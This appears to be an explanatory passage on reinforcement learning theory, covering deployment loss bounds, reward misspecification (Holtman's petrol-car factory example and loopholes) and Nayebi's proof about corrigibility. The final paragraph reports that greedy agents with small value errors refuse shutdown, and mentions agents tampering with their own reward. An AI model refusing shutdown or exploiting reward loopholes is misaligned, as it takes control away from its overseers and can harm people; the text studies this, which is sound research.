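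*Rationality Measurement and Theory for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Qian, Storkey and He, 2026) measures the value lost through an agent's actions in deployment, where even an agent that has learned the optimal values perfectly can act suboptimally. The paper bounds the difference between this loss and the loss in training. One term in the bound accounts for changes in the transition probabilities and grows with the square of the task's length. In experiments with deep Q-networks on two small tasks, such changes were harmful, as the theory predicts.

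Q* also depends on the specified reward, which may not be the one people intended. Better training can reduce ε, but it can't reduce this mismatch. If the two rewards differ by at most β in every situation, the mismatch can increase the loss by as much as 2β/(1−γ), just as errors in estimated rewards can. Tětek and colleagues show that this bound is tight for an agent that maximizes the specified reward exactly.

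The difference between the reward an agent is given and the reward people want can be large. Suppose the people in Holtman's example have turned against petrol cars but have not yet changed the factory's reward function. An agent with exactly correct values for the old reward builds ten petrol cars per step and earns 20. Under the reward people now want, those cars count as −20, while ten electric cars would earn 10. The agent's value error is zero, but it does worse by 30 per step than if it built electric cars. Holtman expects the first version of such a reward function to have loopholes, and warns that people may not survive the discovery of some of them.

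A small value error can guarantee unwanted behaviour, such as refusing to shut down. Nayebi proves that no single reward function can make an agent corrigible in every environment where it can switch itself off or tamper with its own reward. In one part of the proof, the agent earns nothing after shutdown, so Q* is higher for continuing than for shutting down whenever continuing has a positive value. If continuing is worth 5, every greedy agent whose estimates are all less than 2.5 away from Q* refuses to shut down.
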